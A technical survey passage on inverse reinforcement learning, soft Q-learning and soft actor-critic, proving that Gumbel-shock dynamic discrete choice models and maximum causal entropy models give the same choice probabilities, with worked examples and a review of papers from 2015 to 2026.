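### Recovering values before costs

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, ran the framework backwards. The analyst knows the passive dynamics and observes a set of transitions from one state to the next. The method looks for the values v that make these transitions most probable, which means minimising

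Σₛ′ a(s′) v(s′) + Σₛ b(s) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) exp( −v(s′) ),

where a(s′) counts the observed arrivals in a state and b(s) counts the departures. This function is convex. Once the computer has found v, the cost follows from the Bellman equation as q(s) = v(s) + log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)).

The computer therefore never has to solve the control problem, which earlier IRL methods solved repeatedly in an inner loop. Hotz and Miller had avoided the same inner loop in econometrics in 1993, also by inferring values from observed behaviour. The inferred costs are also unique, unlike the rewards in Ng and Russell's problem. But this depends on strong assumptions. The analyst must know the passive dynamics and accept the KL divergence as the control cost, and the remaining cost can depend only on the state.

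Dvijotham and Todorov also identified the decision problem behind maximum entropy IRL. Ziebart and his colleagues had presented their 2008 model as a way to estimate a distribution over paths, without specifying a control problem that this distribution solved. The model's path probabilities are those of an optimal controller in a linearly solvable problem with uniform passive dynamics.

In a test on grids with obstacles, the new method gave the same answer as maximum entropy IRL about 20 times faster. The data came from an ordinary MDP, so the inferred policy was not exact. Its cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on the largest. In a second test, which involved balancing a pendulum upright, the method's average cost was 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the pendulum problem was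 itself linearly solvable and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had to use a coarse set of actions.

### Soft Q-learning

A reinforcement learning program usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. It takes actions and sees what follows. In Q-learning, which dates from 1989, the program keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

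where η is a small step size. The estimates are sure to converge only if the program keeps trying every action in every state. A program that always takes the action with the highest estimate doesn't do this, so engineers commonly add some random actions by hand.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, put the randomness into the objective instead. Their program maximises

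E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H( π(· | sₜ) ) ],

with discounting if the task has no fixed end. The "temperature" α is the worth of a unit of entropy, which the static model called σ. For a short list of actions, the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + βα log Σₐ′ exp( Q(s′, a′)/α ) − Q(s, a) ],

and the policy is the softmax of Q/α. As α falls towards zero, the log-sum approaches the maximum and ordinary Q-learning returns.

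Programs had long chosen actions by a softmax of ordinary Q values, a rule called Boltzmann exploration. Ramachandran and Amir use the same rule to model an imperfect expert. Soft Q-learning also steers the program towards states that will still offer several good options.

Haarnoja and his colleagues wanted to control robots, whose joint forces vary continuously. The sum over actions then becomes an integral, and drawing an action from the softmax is hard. They trained one neural network to estimate Q, and a second to turn random numbers into actions with approximately the softmax probabilities.

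They gave several reasons for wanting a random policy. It keeps exploring alternatives until one proves better. It is also a good starting point for later training, because a robot that has learned to run in every direction can quickly learn to run down a particular corridor. And a robot that knows several ways to do a task has more options if something disturbs it. Their experiments tested the first two claims but not the last, for which they cited Ziebart's thesis.

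The main exploration test put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with two passages that looked identical at first, but a barrier blocked the upper one. Every training run of soft Q-learning found the way through the lower passage, compared with only 60% of runs of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method that learns a single best action for each state. The researchers had designed the maze to be hard for methods that commit to one passage early, so the test shows that entropy can help with this problem but not how common the problem is.

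### Soft actor-critic

The network that drew the actions made soft Q-learning complicated and sometimes slow. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced it with a simpler scheme that alternates between two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy π, using Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[ V(s′) ] and V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) ], where the second average is over the policy's own actions.
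2. Move the policy towards the softmax of Q/α, choosing the closest match (measured by KL divergence) from a convenient family such as Gaussian distributions.

With a finite set of actions and exact calculations, repeating these steps provably leads to the best policy in the family. In practice, neural networks approximate both steps, so the guarantee no longer applies. The "actor" network represents the policy, and the "critic" network estimates its value.

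Both steps also appear in econometrics. Hotz and Miller's estimator solves the same formula for V, with observed choice probabilities in place of π. Moving to the softmax of Q is the policy improvement step in Aguirregabiria and Mira's algorithm, except that their algorithm re-estimates the reward in every round, whereas here the reward is known.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with DDPG and other methods on simulated walking and running tasks, training each method five times. The methods did about equally well on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, including a humanoid figure with 21 action dimensions, soft actor-critic learned faster and earned more reward. DDPG made no progress on the humanoid task.

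These results alone don't show that the entropy was responsible, since the algorithms differed in other ways. A further test on the humanoid gives stronger evidence. Five runs with entropy gave similar results, while five runs of a version with a deterministic policy and no entropy term varied widely. But this test also changed several things at once, because the deterministic version explored by adding fixed noise.

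The temperature α had to suit the scale of the rewards. When rewards were too small relative to α, the policy was nearly uniform and hardly responded to them, and when they were too large, it became almost deterministic early on and converged to a poor solution. Econometricians can set σ to 1 because they estimate the reward too. In reinforcement learning the reward is fixed in advance, so changing the temperature changes the behaviour.

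Both branches are still active. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes a version of Kappen's method that keeps replanning over a moving time horizon, as well as extensions to systems with constraints. The references in *Path integral control in the complex plane* (2026) include a 2026 article that applies the method to quantum systems. On reward inference, Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that the soft Q-learning framework is now prevalent in IRL.

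### Reward inference without listing the states

Ziebart's method needs a backward pass through every state for each trial set of weights. That is feasible for a road map but not for a robot arm, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. From 2016, researchers instead sampled behaviour from a policy that they trained alongside the reward.

*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) represents the cost as a neural network and estimates the normalising sum Z from sampled motions. It improves these samples by training a policy to lower the current cost. The method learned costs for robot manipulation tasks without hand-picked features.

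Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, went straight to the policy. One network, the discriminator D, learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for fooling it:

min over π, max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π).

H is the causal entropy of the policy (*A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics*, 2016). Ho and Ermon reported large gains on complex behaviours in high-dimensional simulations over earlier methods that, like theirs, needed no model of the environment. But their method leaves no useful reward behind. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is one half everywhere, and a constant reward cannot guide a robot in a new setting.

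Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, fixes this by building the discriminator from a reward function and the learner's action probabilities, so a reward function remains after training. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), it can recover rewards that stay valid when the dynamics change. Econometricians require the same of the rewards they estimate.

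### Different reasons for the same equation

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts a "control culture", where the goal is to act well in the world, with an "inference culture", where the goal is to understand it. The reasons for using a log-sum also fall into these two groups.

In control theory, the log-sum comes from how the researcher defines the cost. Todorov argued that the KL divergence is a sensible measure of effort because it reduces to the familiar squared force in continuous problems, but its main attraction was that it made the equation linear. In reinforcement learning, the designer adds entropy so that the program will explore and train reliably. In econometrics, the log-sum arises because information is missing from the analyst's data. Rust could not choose Zurcher's costs for convenience, and Zurcher had made all his decisions before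 Rust saw the records, so there was nothing left to explore.

The difference matters when better data become available. If the Madison bus company had recorded every component failure and every time its service bays were full, Rust could have moved this information from the shocks into the state. The remaining shocks would have been smaller, and the model would have been closer to the ordinary Bellman equation. Better records would not change a robot's temperature, because the engineer sets it.

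Engineers can also remove the randomness after training. Haarnoja and colleagues tested their trained robots using the average action in each state instead of a random draw, which generally increased the reward. Econometricians have to keep the shocks in the bus model because it can't account for Zurcher's decisions without them.

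## The proof that the two models give the same choice probabilities

Econometricians and machine learning researchers used the soft Bellman equation for different reasons, but Kang proves that their models give the same choice probabilities.

### The theorem

Suppose the two models share the same states, actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), reward function r(s, a), discount factor β and starting point. Suppose also that there are finitely many actions, the rewards are bounded and β is below 1.

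- In the shock model, the decision-maker sees a shock ε(a) for each action before choosing, and maximises the expected discounted total of r(s, a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent across actions and periods, and each has a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1.
- In the entropy model there are no shocks. The decision-maker chooses the probabilities π(a | s) themselves, and maximises the expected discounted total of r(s, a) + H(π(· | s)). H is the entropy of the choice in the current state, and its weight is 1.

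The theorem states that both models have the same choice-specific values Q(s, a) and the same choice probabilities in every state. Every possible record of states and actions therefore has the same probability under both models. The reward can be any bounded function, not just a weighted sum of features.

The conditions on the mean and scale of the shocks only fix the units. If the shocks have scale σ, the entropy must have weight σ. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, researchers in both fields normally set σ to 1.

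The mean matters even less, because changing it shifts the Q of every action by the same amount and so leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A Gumbel variable with the usual formula exp(−exp(−ε)) has a mean of 0.577 (Euler's constant), not zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) uses this version, so its soft Bellman equation has an extra 0.577 on the right-hand side. This raises every Q by 0.577 × β/(1 − β), which is 0.577 if β is 0.5 and about 5,770 at Rust's value of 0.9999.

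### The proof

The proof first compares the two models in a single state, holding the values of future states fixed, and then shows that the models must also agree on those values.

**Step 1: the shock model in one state.** Each action is worth Q(a) + ε(a), and the decision-maker takes the best. Write L for the log-sum, log Σ exp(Q(b)), and c for 0.577. The chance that action *b* is worth less than some number y is exp(−exp(Q(b) − c − y)). To find the probability density for action *a* winning with a value of exactly y, we multiply the density of *a*'s own value at y by the chance that every other action is worth less. The result simplifies to

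exp(Q(a) − L) × [ exp(L − c − y) exp(−exp(L − c − y)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the density of a Gumbel variable with mean L, and *a* does not appear in it. Three facts follow:

1. The density in brackets integrates to 1, so action *a* wins with probability π(a) = exp(Q(a) − L). This is the logit formula.
2. The value of the best action averages L.
3. It averages L whichever action wins.

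The third fact may seem surprising, because one might expect people who choose an unattractive action to end up worse off. But an action with a low Q wins only if its shock is unusually favourable, and with Gumbel shocks the two effects cancel exactly. Hence Q(a) plus the average shock of a chosen *a* must equal L, which gives

E[ ε(a) | a is chosen ] = L − Q(a) = −log π(a).

This is the identity that Hotz and Miller's estimator relies on. Weighting it by how often the decision-maker chooses each action gives Σ π(a) × (−log π(a)), the entropy of the choice. The average value of the best action is therefore

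L = Σ π(a) Q(a) + H(π).

**Step 2: the entropy model in one state.** Here the decision-maker picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a) Q(a) + H(q). The Lagrange multiplier argument for the commuter would solve this, but Step 1 offers a shorter way. Since Q(a) = L + log π(a), the objective equals

L − Σ q(a) log[ q(a) / π(a) ].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, so the total is highest when q = π. This is the logit formula again, and the maximum is again L.

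**Step 3: the future.** In both models, then, the value of arriving in state s′ is log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)), and Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′)).

This equation is a contraction, as Rust proved for his version, so it has only one solution. Both models therefore have the same Q, and Step 1 or Step 2 turns it into the same choice probabilities. The starting point and the transitions are also the same, so each record has the same probability under both models.

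If the problem ends after a fixed number of periods, we can apply the first two steps to the last period and work backwards. That argument does not need a contraction, so it also works without discounting.

### A machine that is new or worn

A small example shows the two calculations side by side. A manager has one machine, which is either new or worn. Keeping it pays 0 if it is new and −1 if it is worn, and the machine is worn next period. Replacing it pays −2, and the machine is new next period. The discount factor is 0.5. The soft Bellman equation becomes

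V(new) = log[ exp(0.5 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.5 V(new)) ]

V(worn) = log[ exp(−1 + 0.5 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.5 V(new)) ].

The solution is V(new) = −0.391 and V(worn) = −1.142. Repeated substitution starting from zero gets within about 0.001 of both values in ten rounds. With these values, keeping the machine has a Q of −0.571 if it is new and −1.571 if it is worn, while replacing it has a Q of −2.196 in either state.

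In the shock model, the manager replaces a worn machine if the shock to replacing exceeds the shock to keeping by more than the gap in Q, which is 0.625. The difference between the shocks has a logistic distribution, so this happens with probability 1/(1 + e^0.625), or 34.9%. For a new machine the gap is 1.625 and the probability is 16.5%.

In the entropy model, the manager of a worn machine chooses the replacement probability p to maximise −1.571(1 − p) − 2.196p + H(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives log[(1 − p)/p] = 0.625, so p is 34.9%. The same calculation for a new machine gives 16.5%.

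We can also check the identity for the shocks:

| | New machine | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of replacement | 16.5% | 34.9% |
| Average shock when the manager replaces | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| Average shock when the manager keeps | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Average shock over all decisions | 0.447 | 0.647 |
| Entropy of the choice | 0.447 | 0.647 |

For the worn machine, the average Q of the chosen action is −1.789. Adding 0.647 gives −1.142, the value we started from.

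The theorem holds for any reward function, so the two models also give the same choice probabilities when the rewards change. If the price of replacement fell from 2 to 1.5, both would predict that the manager replaces 23.7% of new machines and 45.7% of worn ones. An econometrician can therefore compute counterfactuals with software written for either model, provided that σ stays the same after the change.

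### From equal probabilities to equal estimates

Because the models give every record the same probability, they have the same likelihood, and maximising it gives the same reward function. Ziebart and his colleagues, however, described the search as matching feature totals. To connect the two descriptions, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s, a). Let Gₖ(s) be the discounted total of feature *k* that the model predicts from state *s* onwards.

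The logarithm of a choice probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). Raising θₖ slightly raises V(s) by Gₖ(s) per unit, and raises Q(s, a) by fₖ(s, a) plus β times the average Gₖ of the next state. If we weight the decision at time t by βᵗ and add up the derivatives over a complete history, most of the terms cancel. What remains is

Σₜ βᵗ fₖ(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₖ(s₀) + Σₜ βᵗ⁺¹ [ E( Gₖ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ) − Gₖ(sₜ₊₁) ].

The first term is the demonstrated total of feature *k* and the second is the predicted total, so their difference is the feature-matching gradient. The last sum measures luck by comparing the states people could expect to reach with those they reached. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) uses the equality of the gradients to show that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL solve the same estimation problem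 when the reward is linear in the features.

Because of the weights βᵗ, the formula is the derivative of what *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the discounted likelihood, in which later decisions count for less. Rust's likelihood counts all decisions equally. In the machine example, discounting gives the third decision a quarter of the weight of the first. At Rust's monthly β of 0.9999, a decision ten years after the first would still have 98.8% of its weight. If the model is correct and identifies the weights θ, the estimates from both likelihoods approach the true θ as the number of separate histories grows, but they will usually differ in a particular sample.

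The versions also differ in how easy they are to maximise. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2022) proves that, for linear rewards, the discounted likelihood without the luck term is the dual of the entropy problem and is therefore concave. By contrast, the paper reports that Rust's undiscounted likelihood is not concave for one group of his buses.

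The luck term is always zero for the machine, because each action has only one possible outcome, but it is zero only on average for Zurcher's buses, because their monthly mileage varies. Zeng and his colleagues drop the term and use the known transition probabilities instead. They also give a limit on the remaining sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of histories. But the limit is proportional to 1/(1 − β), which makes it 5,000 times as loose at Rust's discount factor as at 0.5, and so of little use for patient decision-makers.

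If the reward is a neural network, the derivatives of the reward with respect to its parameters replace the features, and maximum likelihood works the same way. The *Primer* points out that the original justification, choosing the most random policy that matches given totals, no longer applies. The theorem about choice probabilities still holds.

### Where the match ends

The theorem concerns causal entropy, but the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL used the entropy of whole paths. The *Primer* shows that path entropy is the sum of the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions. Transitions on a road map are deterministic, so their entropy is zero and the Pittsburgh taxi model is equivalent to a DDC model without discounting.

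The two models give different choice probabilities when transitions are random. Path entropy then includes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy" from the environment. Suppose a safe action and a gamble are equally good on average, and the gamble has two equally likely outcomes. A decision-maker who maximises reward plus path entropy gets a bonus of log 2 for the gamble, and so takes it twice as often as the safe action. Gumbel shocks don't favour the gamble, because every action's shock averages zero before the decision-maker sees it.

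The approximate formula of 2008, which failed in the railway example, can even give a path a higher probability than any real policy could achieve, given the chance events along that path.

Bayesian IRL falls outside the theorem because it puts ordinary Q values into the softmax. Without shocks, the best policy for our machine is never to replace it, so a new machine is worth −1 and a worn one −2. The softmax then gives a replacement probability of 18.2% for a new machine and 37.8% for a worn one, compared with 16.5% and 34.9% in the theorem's two models.

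The difference arises because a new machine is worth 1 more than a worn one in ordinary values, but only 0.75 more in soft values. Keeping and replacing are closer in value when the machine is worn, so the manager gains more from responding to the shocks, which offsets part of the loss from wear. The gap between the two approaches disappears if actions don't affect the future.

If the shocks are not Gumbel, the function that Chiong, Galichon and Shum derived replaces entropy. The choice of distribution matters most for rare decisions. If we keep Rust's estimated replacement cost but give the shocks a normal distribution with the same variance, the monthly chance that Zurcher replaces a brand-new engine falls from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 70 million. An econometrician who assumed normal shocks would estimate a different replacement cost, which would narrow the gap.

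Neither of the theorem's models allows for shocks that last several periods, but Rust's test found signs of such shocks in the data for the newer buses. Because the models make identical predictions, his result is equally strong evidence against a maximum causal entropy model with the same states and rewards. Rawat and Rust cite Reich (2018) on estimating models with persistent shocks, but describe such methods as still burdensome.

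### Hidden benefits, mistakes or effort

The randomness also means something different in each model. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) concludes that this difference is not critical, because both models lead to the same inferred rewards. The difference doesn't matter for inferring r, but a researcher who asks whether people are better off also has to decide whether to count the shocks.

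If the owner forbids the manager to replace the machine, a new machine's observable payoffs total −1 after discounting, because they are 0 now and −1 in every later period. If the manager is free to choose, the observable total falls to −1.438, because the manager sometimes pays for replacements. The discounted shocks, or equivalently the discounted entropy, add 1.047 and raise the total to −0.391.

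If the shocks represent real costs and benefits that the analyst can't see, the manager had good reasons for those replacements and the ban does harm. But the *Primer* describes the entropy term as a way to treat an expert's poor choices as random mistakes. In that case, the 1.047 is not a benefit to anyone, and the ban prevents mistakes.

Zeng and his colleagues mention a third interpretation, in which deciding takes mental effort. Choosing at random takes none, and the effort of departing from equal probabilities is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from them. With two actions, this divergence is log 2 minus the entropy, so the manager's objective differs from the entropy model's only by a constant and the behaviour is the same. If some states offered more actions than others, the constant would vary between states and could change behaviour. A ban would spare the manager the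 effort of deciding.

| Interpretation of the randomness | Total if the manager decides | Total under the ban | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs and benefits | −0.391 | −1 | −0.609 |
| Mistakes | −1.438 | −1 | +0.438 |
| Effort of deciding | −1.777 | −1 | +0.777 |

All three interpretations imply replacement probabilities of 16.5% and 34.9%, so even unlimited records of the manager's choices could not show whether the ban is a good idea. The owner would need another kind of evidence, such as the manager's reasons for each replacement and a check on whether those reasons were sound.

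## Papers that joined the two literatures, 2015 to 2026

Herders in the dry parts of East Africa move their animals to wherever they expect to find grass and water. Policymakers would like to know how herders would respond if the climate changed or if someone closed off part of the land, but they seldom know what herders look for in a place. In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, Ermon, Xue and colleagues (2015) inferred these preferences from recorded movements. They described the task as an IRL problem and used a DDC model to solve it. They also proved that DDC models generalise maximum entropy IRL.

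Ziebart's 2008 model is a special case of the dynamic discrete choice (DDC) model, with no discounting and one certain outcome for each action. DDC models can also describe herders who care less about next month than about today and can't be sure it will rain where they are going.

Ermon and his colleagues fitted their model to satellite and survey data, including three years of herders' movements in Ethiopia. They reported that their learning algorithm, SPL-GD, was considerably faster than the best existing one and that their model considerably outperformed other approaches on these movements. The model's performance is good evidence that it describes what herders did, but weaker evidence for the forecasts the researchers had in mind, since testing those would require records from before and after a change in climate or access.

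Two years later, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) applied Hotz and Miller's estimator to IRL. Ziebart's algorithm has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for each set of reward weights it tries, but Hotz and Miller's estimator let them estimate the weights without these repeated solutions.

### Routes that overlap

Like McFadden's logit model, maximum entropy IRL has the red bus/blue bus problem, because it treats nearly identical routes as separate alternatives. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) drew on econometric work on route choice to correct this.

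In their example, one route costs 5. Two other routes share a road that costs 4 and then split into streets that cost 1 each. All three routes cost 5, so Ziebart's model gives each a probability of one third. But the last two are nearly the same route, so one would expect about half the drivers to take the first route.

Mai and colleagues gave the entropy of the choice in each state its own weight, μ(s), which they estimated along with the rewards. If we write V(s) for the value of a state, their recursion becomes

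V(s) = μ(s) log Σₐ exp( [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] / μ(s) ).

This is Ziebart's model when μ(s) equals 1 everywhere. In the example, the fork between the two short streets has weight μ and adds μ log 2 to the value of the shared road. The separate route has a probability of 33% if μ is 1, 41% if μ is 0.5, and nearly 50% if μ is close to zero. The odds between two routes can now depend on a third. If one of the short streets becomes much more attractive, the other loses a larger share of its drivers to it than the separate route does.

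In econometric terms, this recursion is a DDC model in which the scale of the Gumbel shocks differs from state to state. A small μ at the fork means that drivers know little about the two short streets beyond what the analyst knows. Mai and colleagues derived the model from entropy alone, without mentioning shocks. They also showed that a version of Ziebart's worst-case guarantee holds for the model when the forecasting penalty uses the new weights.

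They tested it on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, using 80% of the trips for training. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of intersections. The entropy weight depended on how many links led into and out of each state. The last column of the table is for the rewards from the generalised model with every μ reset to 1.

| Test trips | Ziebart's model | Generalised model | Generalised rewards, μ = 1 |
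|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −566.4 | −523.4 | −613.8 |
| Average share of route matched | 87.6% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trips at least 90% matched | 63.5% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

Averaged over about 366 test trips, the gain in log-probability makes a typical driver's actual route about 12% more probable. The last column shows that the rewards, if reused without their entropy weights, predict route probabilities worse than the rewards from Ziebart's simpler model do.

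Mai and colleagues also simulated 200 trips on a five-by-five grid, where a move succeeds 80% of the time. The generalised model raised the total log-probability of the 40 test trips from −533.1 to −241.9, and its estimated rewards were closer to the true ones. This gain is harder to interpret because the generalised model had an extra parameter for each of the 25 cells, and because the simulated traveller always chose the best move, which neither model correctly describes.

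### One family of estimators

In 2021 Sharma, Kitani and Groeger returned to the subject with two co-authors, Navyata Sanghvi and Shinnosuke Usami. Sanghvi and colleagues compared four methods: Rust's nested fixed point algorithm (NFXP), Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator, Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood, and Ziebart's maximum causal entropy IRL. They showed that all four look for the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrated actions most probable under a softmax of Q, where

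Q(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ ρ(a′ | s′) [ Q(s′, a′) − log ρ(a′ | s′) ].

Here ρ is a reference policy, which the expert supposedly follows from the next period on. The methods differ in where ρ comes from.

| Method | Reference policy ρ | Work for each trial value of θ |
|---|---|---|
| NFXP and maximum causal entropy IRL | The model's own policy at that θ | Solve the soft Bellman equation |
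| Hotz and Miller | Choice frequencies in the data | One policy improvement |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | Choice frequencies, then the policy from the previous round | One policy improvement |

NFXP and Ziebart's method share a row because their gradients are equal when the reward is linear in the features. Sanghvi and colleagues proved this for gradients averaged over the expert's true distribution of paths, which removes the sampling error that makes the two gradients differ in a finite sample.

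Having a common form let them ask when the shortcuts are worth taking. With a fixed reference policy, the computer can work out in advance how often someone who starts with a given action will later reach each state. Every trial value of θ then needs only matrix multiplication. Their average training times, in seconds, were these:

| Test problem | Maximum causal entropy | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Hotz and Miller |
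|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Grid with coloured objects, 256 states | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, 1,024 states | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| The same, 4,096 states | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

On the coloured grids, Hotz and Miller's method was 13 times as fast as Ziebart's with 256 states and 103 times as fast with 4,096. These ratios probably overstate its advantage on the smaller problems, because Sanghvi and colleagues describe solving the soft Bellman equation by repeated substitution, the slow method that Iskhakov and colleagues had objected to in Su and Judd's comparison.

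The shortcuts lost accuracy in one of the three settings, a grid with a path, obstacles and a goal, where the reward depended only on which of these a cell contained. Ziebart's method did well there with little data because it needs only the totals of how often the expert entered each kind of cell, and a few demonstrations are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles. The shortcuts require an estimate of what the expert would do in every cell, including cells the expert never entered, so they did poorly until there were many more demonstrations.

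Hotz and his colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 1994, with mileage cells in which no engine was ever replaced. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's bus experiments, a second round of pseudo-likelihood had removed nearly all of the avoidable error, but those experiments had 5,000 observations and only one state variable. On the obstacle grid, pseudo-likelihood also did poorly when there were few demonstrations.

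In the hill-climbing problem, each state had its own feature. A demonstration then gives no information about states it doesn't visit, so Ziebart's method lost its advantage. All the methods did badly with little data and about equally well once there were around 400 demonstrations. The results were similar on the coloured grids, where the reward was a neural network. A researcher with plenty of data therefore loses little by taking the shortcut, but one with scarce data and a few informative features should solve the decision problem in full.

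### Traffic sensors in Fortaleza

Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), a Brazilian team, reached the same model by repeating Rust's derivation in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that IRL treats drivers as if they chose their turns by chance. In their view, drivers choose the best route, and the choice looks random only because an observer doesn't know everything the drivers know. Rust had made much the same point about Zurcher.

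They added a hidden part to the state, as Rust had, and independent Gumbel errors again led to the log-sum recursion and the softmax policy. Rawat and Rust call this a rediscovery of the DDC approach. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues then proved that maximum entropy IRL is the special case of DDC with Gumbel errors and a discount factor of 1. In their model, drivers always arrive at the location they chose, so the proof does not cover choices with random outcomes.

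Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues paid more attention than Ziebart had to whether the values exist. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation is no longer a contraction. But the exponentials of the values satisfy a set of linear equations, one for each location, and solving these adds up infinitely many routes without listing them. They state that the values exist whenever the matrix in these equations is invertible.

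That condition is not quite enough. Suppose a driver can go straight to the destination or first drive laps around either of two blocks, and each lap lowers the driver's utility by 0.5. Each extra lap doubles the number of possible routes but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so the total weight of all routes is infinite. The matrix is still invertible, but the solution is a negative number, which has no real logarithm. The value exists only if each lap lowers utility by more than log 2, or about 0.69.

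The researchers used number plates recorded by 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, a city of about three million people, between 4 and 8 p.m. on a Friday in September 2017. Sensors give much sparser data than satellite positioning, and two consecutive sensors on a trip could be several kilometres apart. The researchers counted a new trip whenever a car went unseen for more than 30 minutes. They dropped trips with fewer than six sightings, which left 48,920, and held back a fifth of these for testing.

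The reward had two features, the shortest distance to the next sensor and the average time needed to reach it. With both features on comparable scales, Bayesian inference gave an estimated weight of 13.67 on time and 0.00008 on distance. Drivers in the Friday rush hour apparently cared about travel time and hardly at all about distance. The data covered only those four hours, so they can't show whether the same drivers would give distance more weight on an empty road.

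The model can also predict the next sensor when the driver's destination is unknown. It averages the predictions for every possible destination, giving more weight to destinations that make the route so far look sensible. Ziebart and his colleagues had used the same reasoning to guess taxi drivers' destinations.

### Who was first

Sanghvi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to make explicit connections between the four methods. Whether they were first depends on what counts as a connection, which could mean noticing that two models are alike, proving that one model contains the other, or proving that two estimators give the same answer.

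The first time someone noticed the likeness is the hardest step to date, because the remark may be in a footnote or a talk. For single choices, Wegener and Graef had derived the logit formula both from shocks and from entropy by 1982. For sequences of choices, Ziebart and his colleagues came close in 2009. They suggested that behaviour may look random because the agent has information the observer lacks, which is how Rust interpreted his shocks, but they derived their model from entropy. Sanghvi and colleagues credit the 2017 paper by Sharma, Kitani and Groeger with observing the connection between maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice models. Ermon and his colleagues must have seen a connection by 2015, since they proved a theorem about it.

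That theorem also gives them the better claim to being the first to prove that one model contains the other. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues published a similar proof six years later, which usefully sets out every step from the shocks to the path probabilities.

The estimators are equal partly because the models give the same probabilities, and therefore the same likelihoods. Once Ermon and his colleagues had shown that the 2008 model was a kind of DDC model, little more was needed to conclude that Rust's method and Ziebart's would give the same estimates on a road map.

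Sanghvi and colleagues published that step and went further. They compared the gradients directly, allowed for random outcomes, and brought the two-step and pseudo-likelihood estimators into the same family. Their claim to be first is reasonable for this family of estimators but too broad if it refers to the models. For single choices, Anas had already proved in 1983 that entropy and random utility lead to the same estimates.

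### Saving work in the inner loop

After these papers, researchers increasingly treated DDC and IRL as one estimation problem and combined methods from both. Much of this work is meant to reduce the computation needed to solve the decision problem repeatedly.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation with High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia never solve the decision-maker's problem completely. Their algorithm improves the policy once, adjusts the reward parameters once, and repeats. A bound in the article's supplement helps to explain why this can work. If L is the most that one period's reward can change per unit of change in the parameters, then no Q value changes by more than L/(1 − β) per unit, so the old values are still nearly right after a small enough adjustment. The bound loosens as β approaches 1, so a very patient decision-maker may require much smaller adjustments.

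O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the margin methods that Ziebart's approach had largely displaced, comparing NFXP with Ng and Russell's linear programming method and with the projection method, a version of Abbeel and Ng's search. In each round, the projection method sets the next reward weights to the difference between the expert's feature totals and those of the closest mixture of policies found so far. It has to solve the decision problem only once per round.

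The same comparison is a chapter of O'Briant's dissertation, *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*. In simulations, the projection method was slightly less accurate than NFXP, but margin-based IRL needed significantly less computation.

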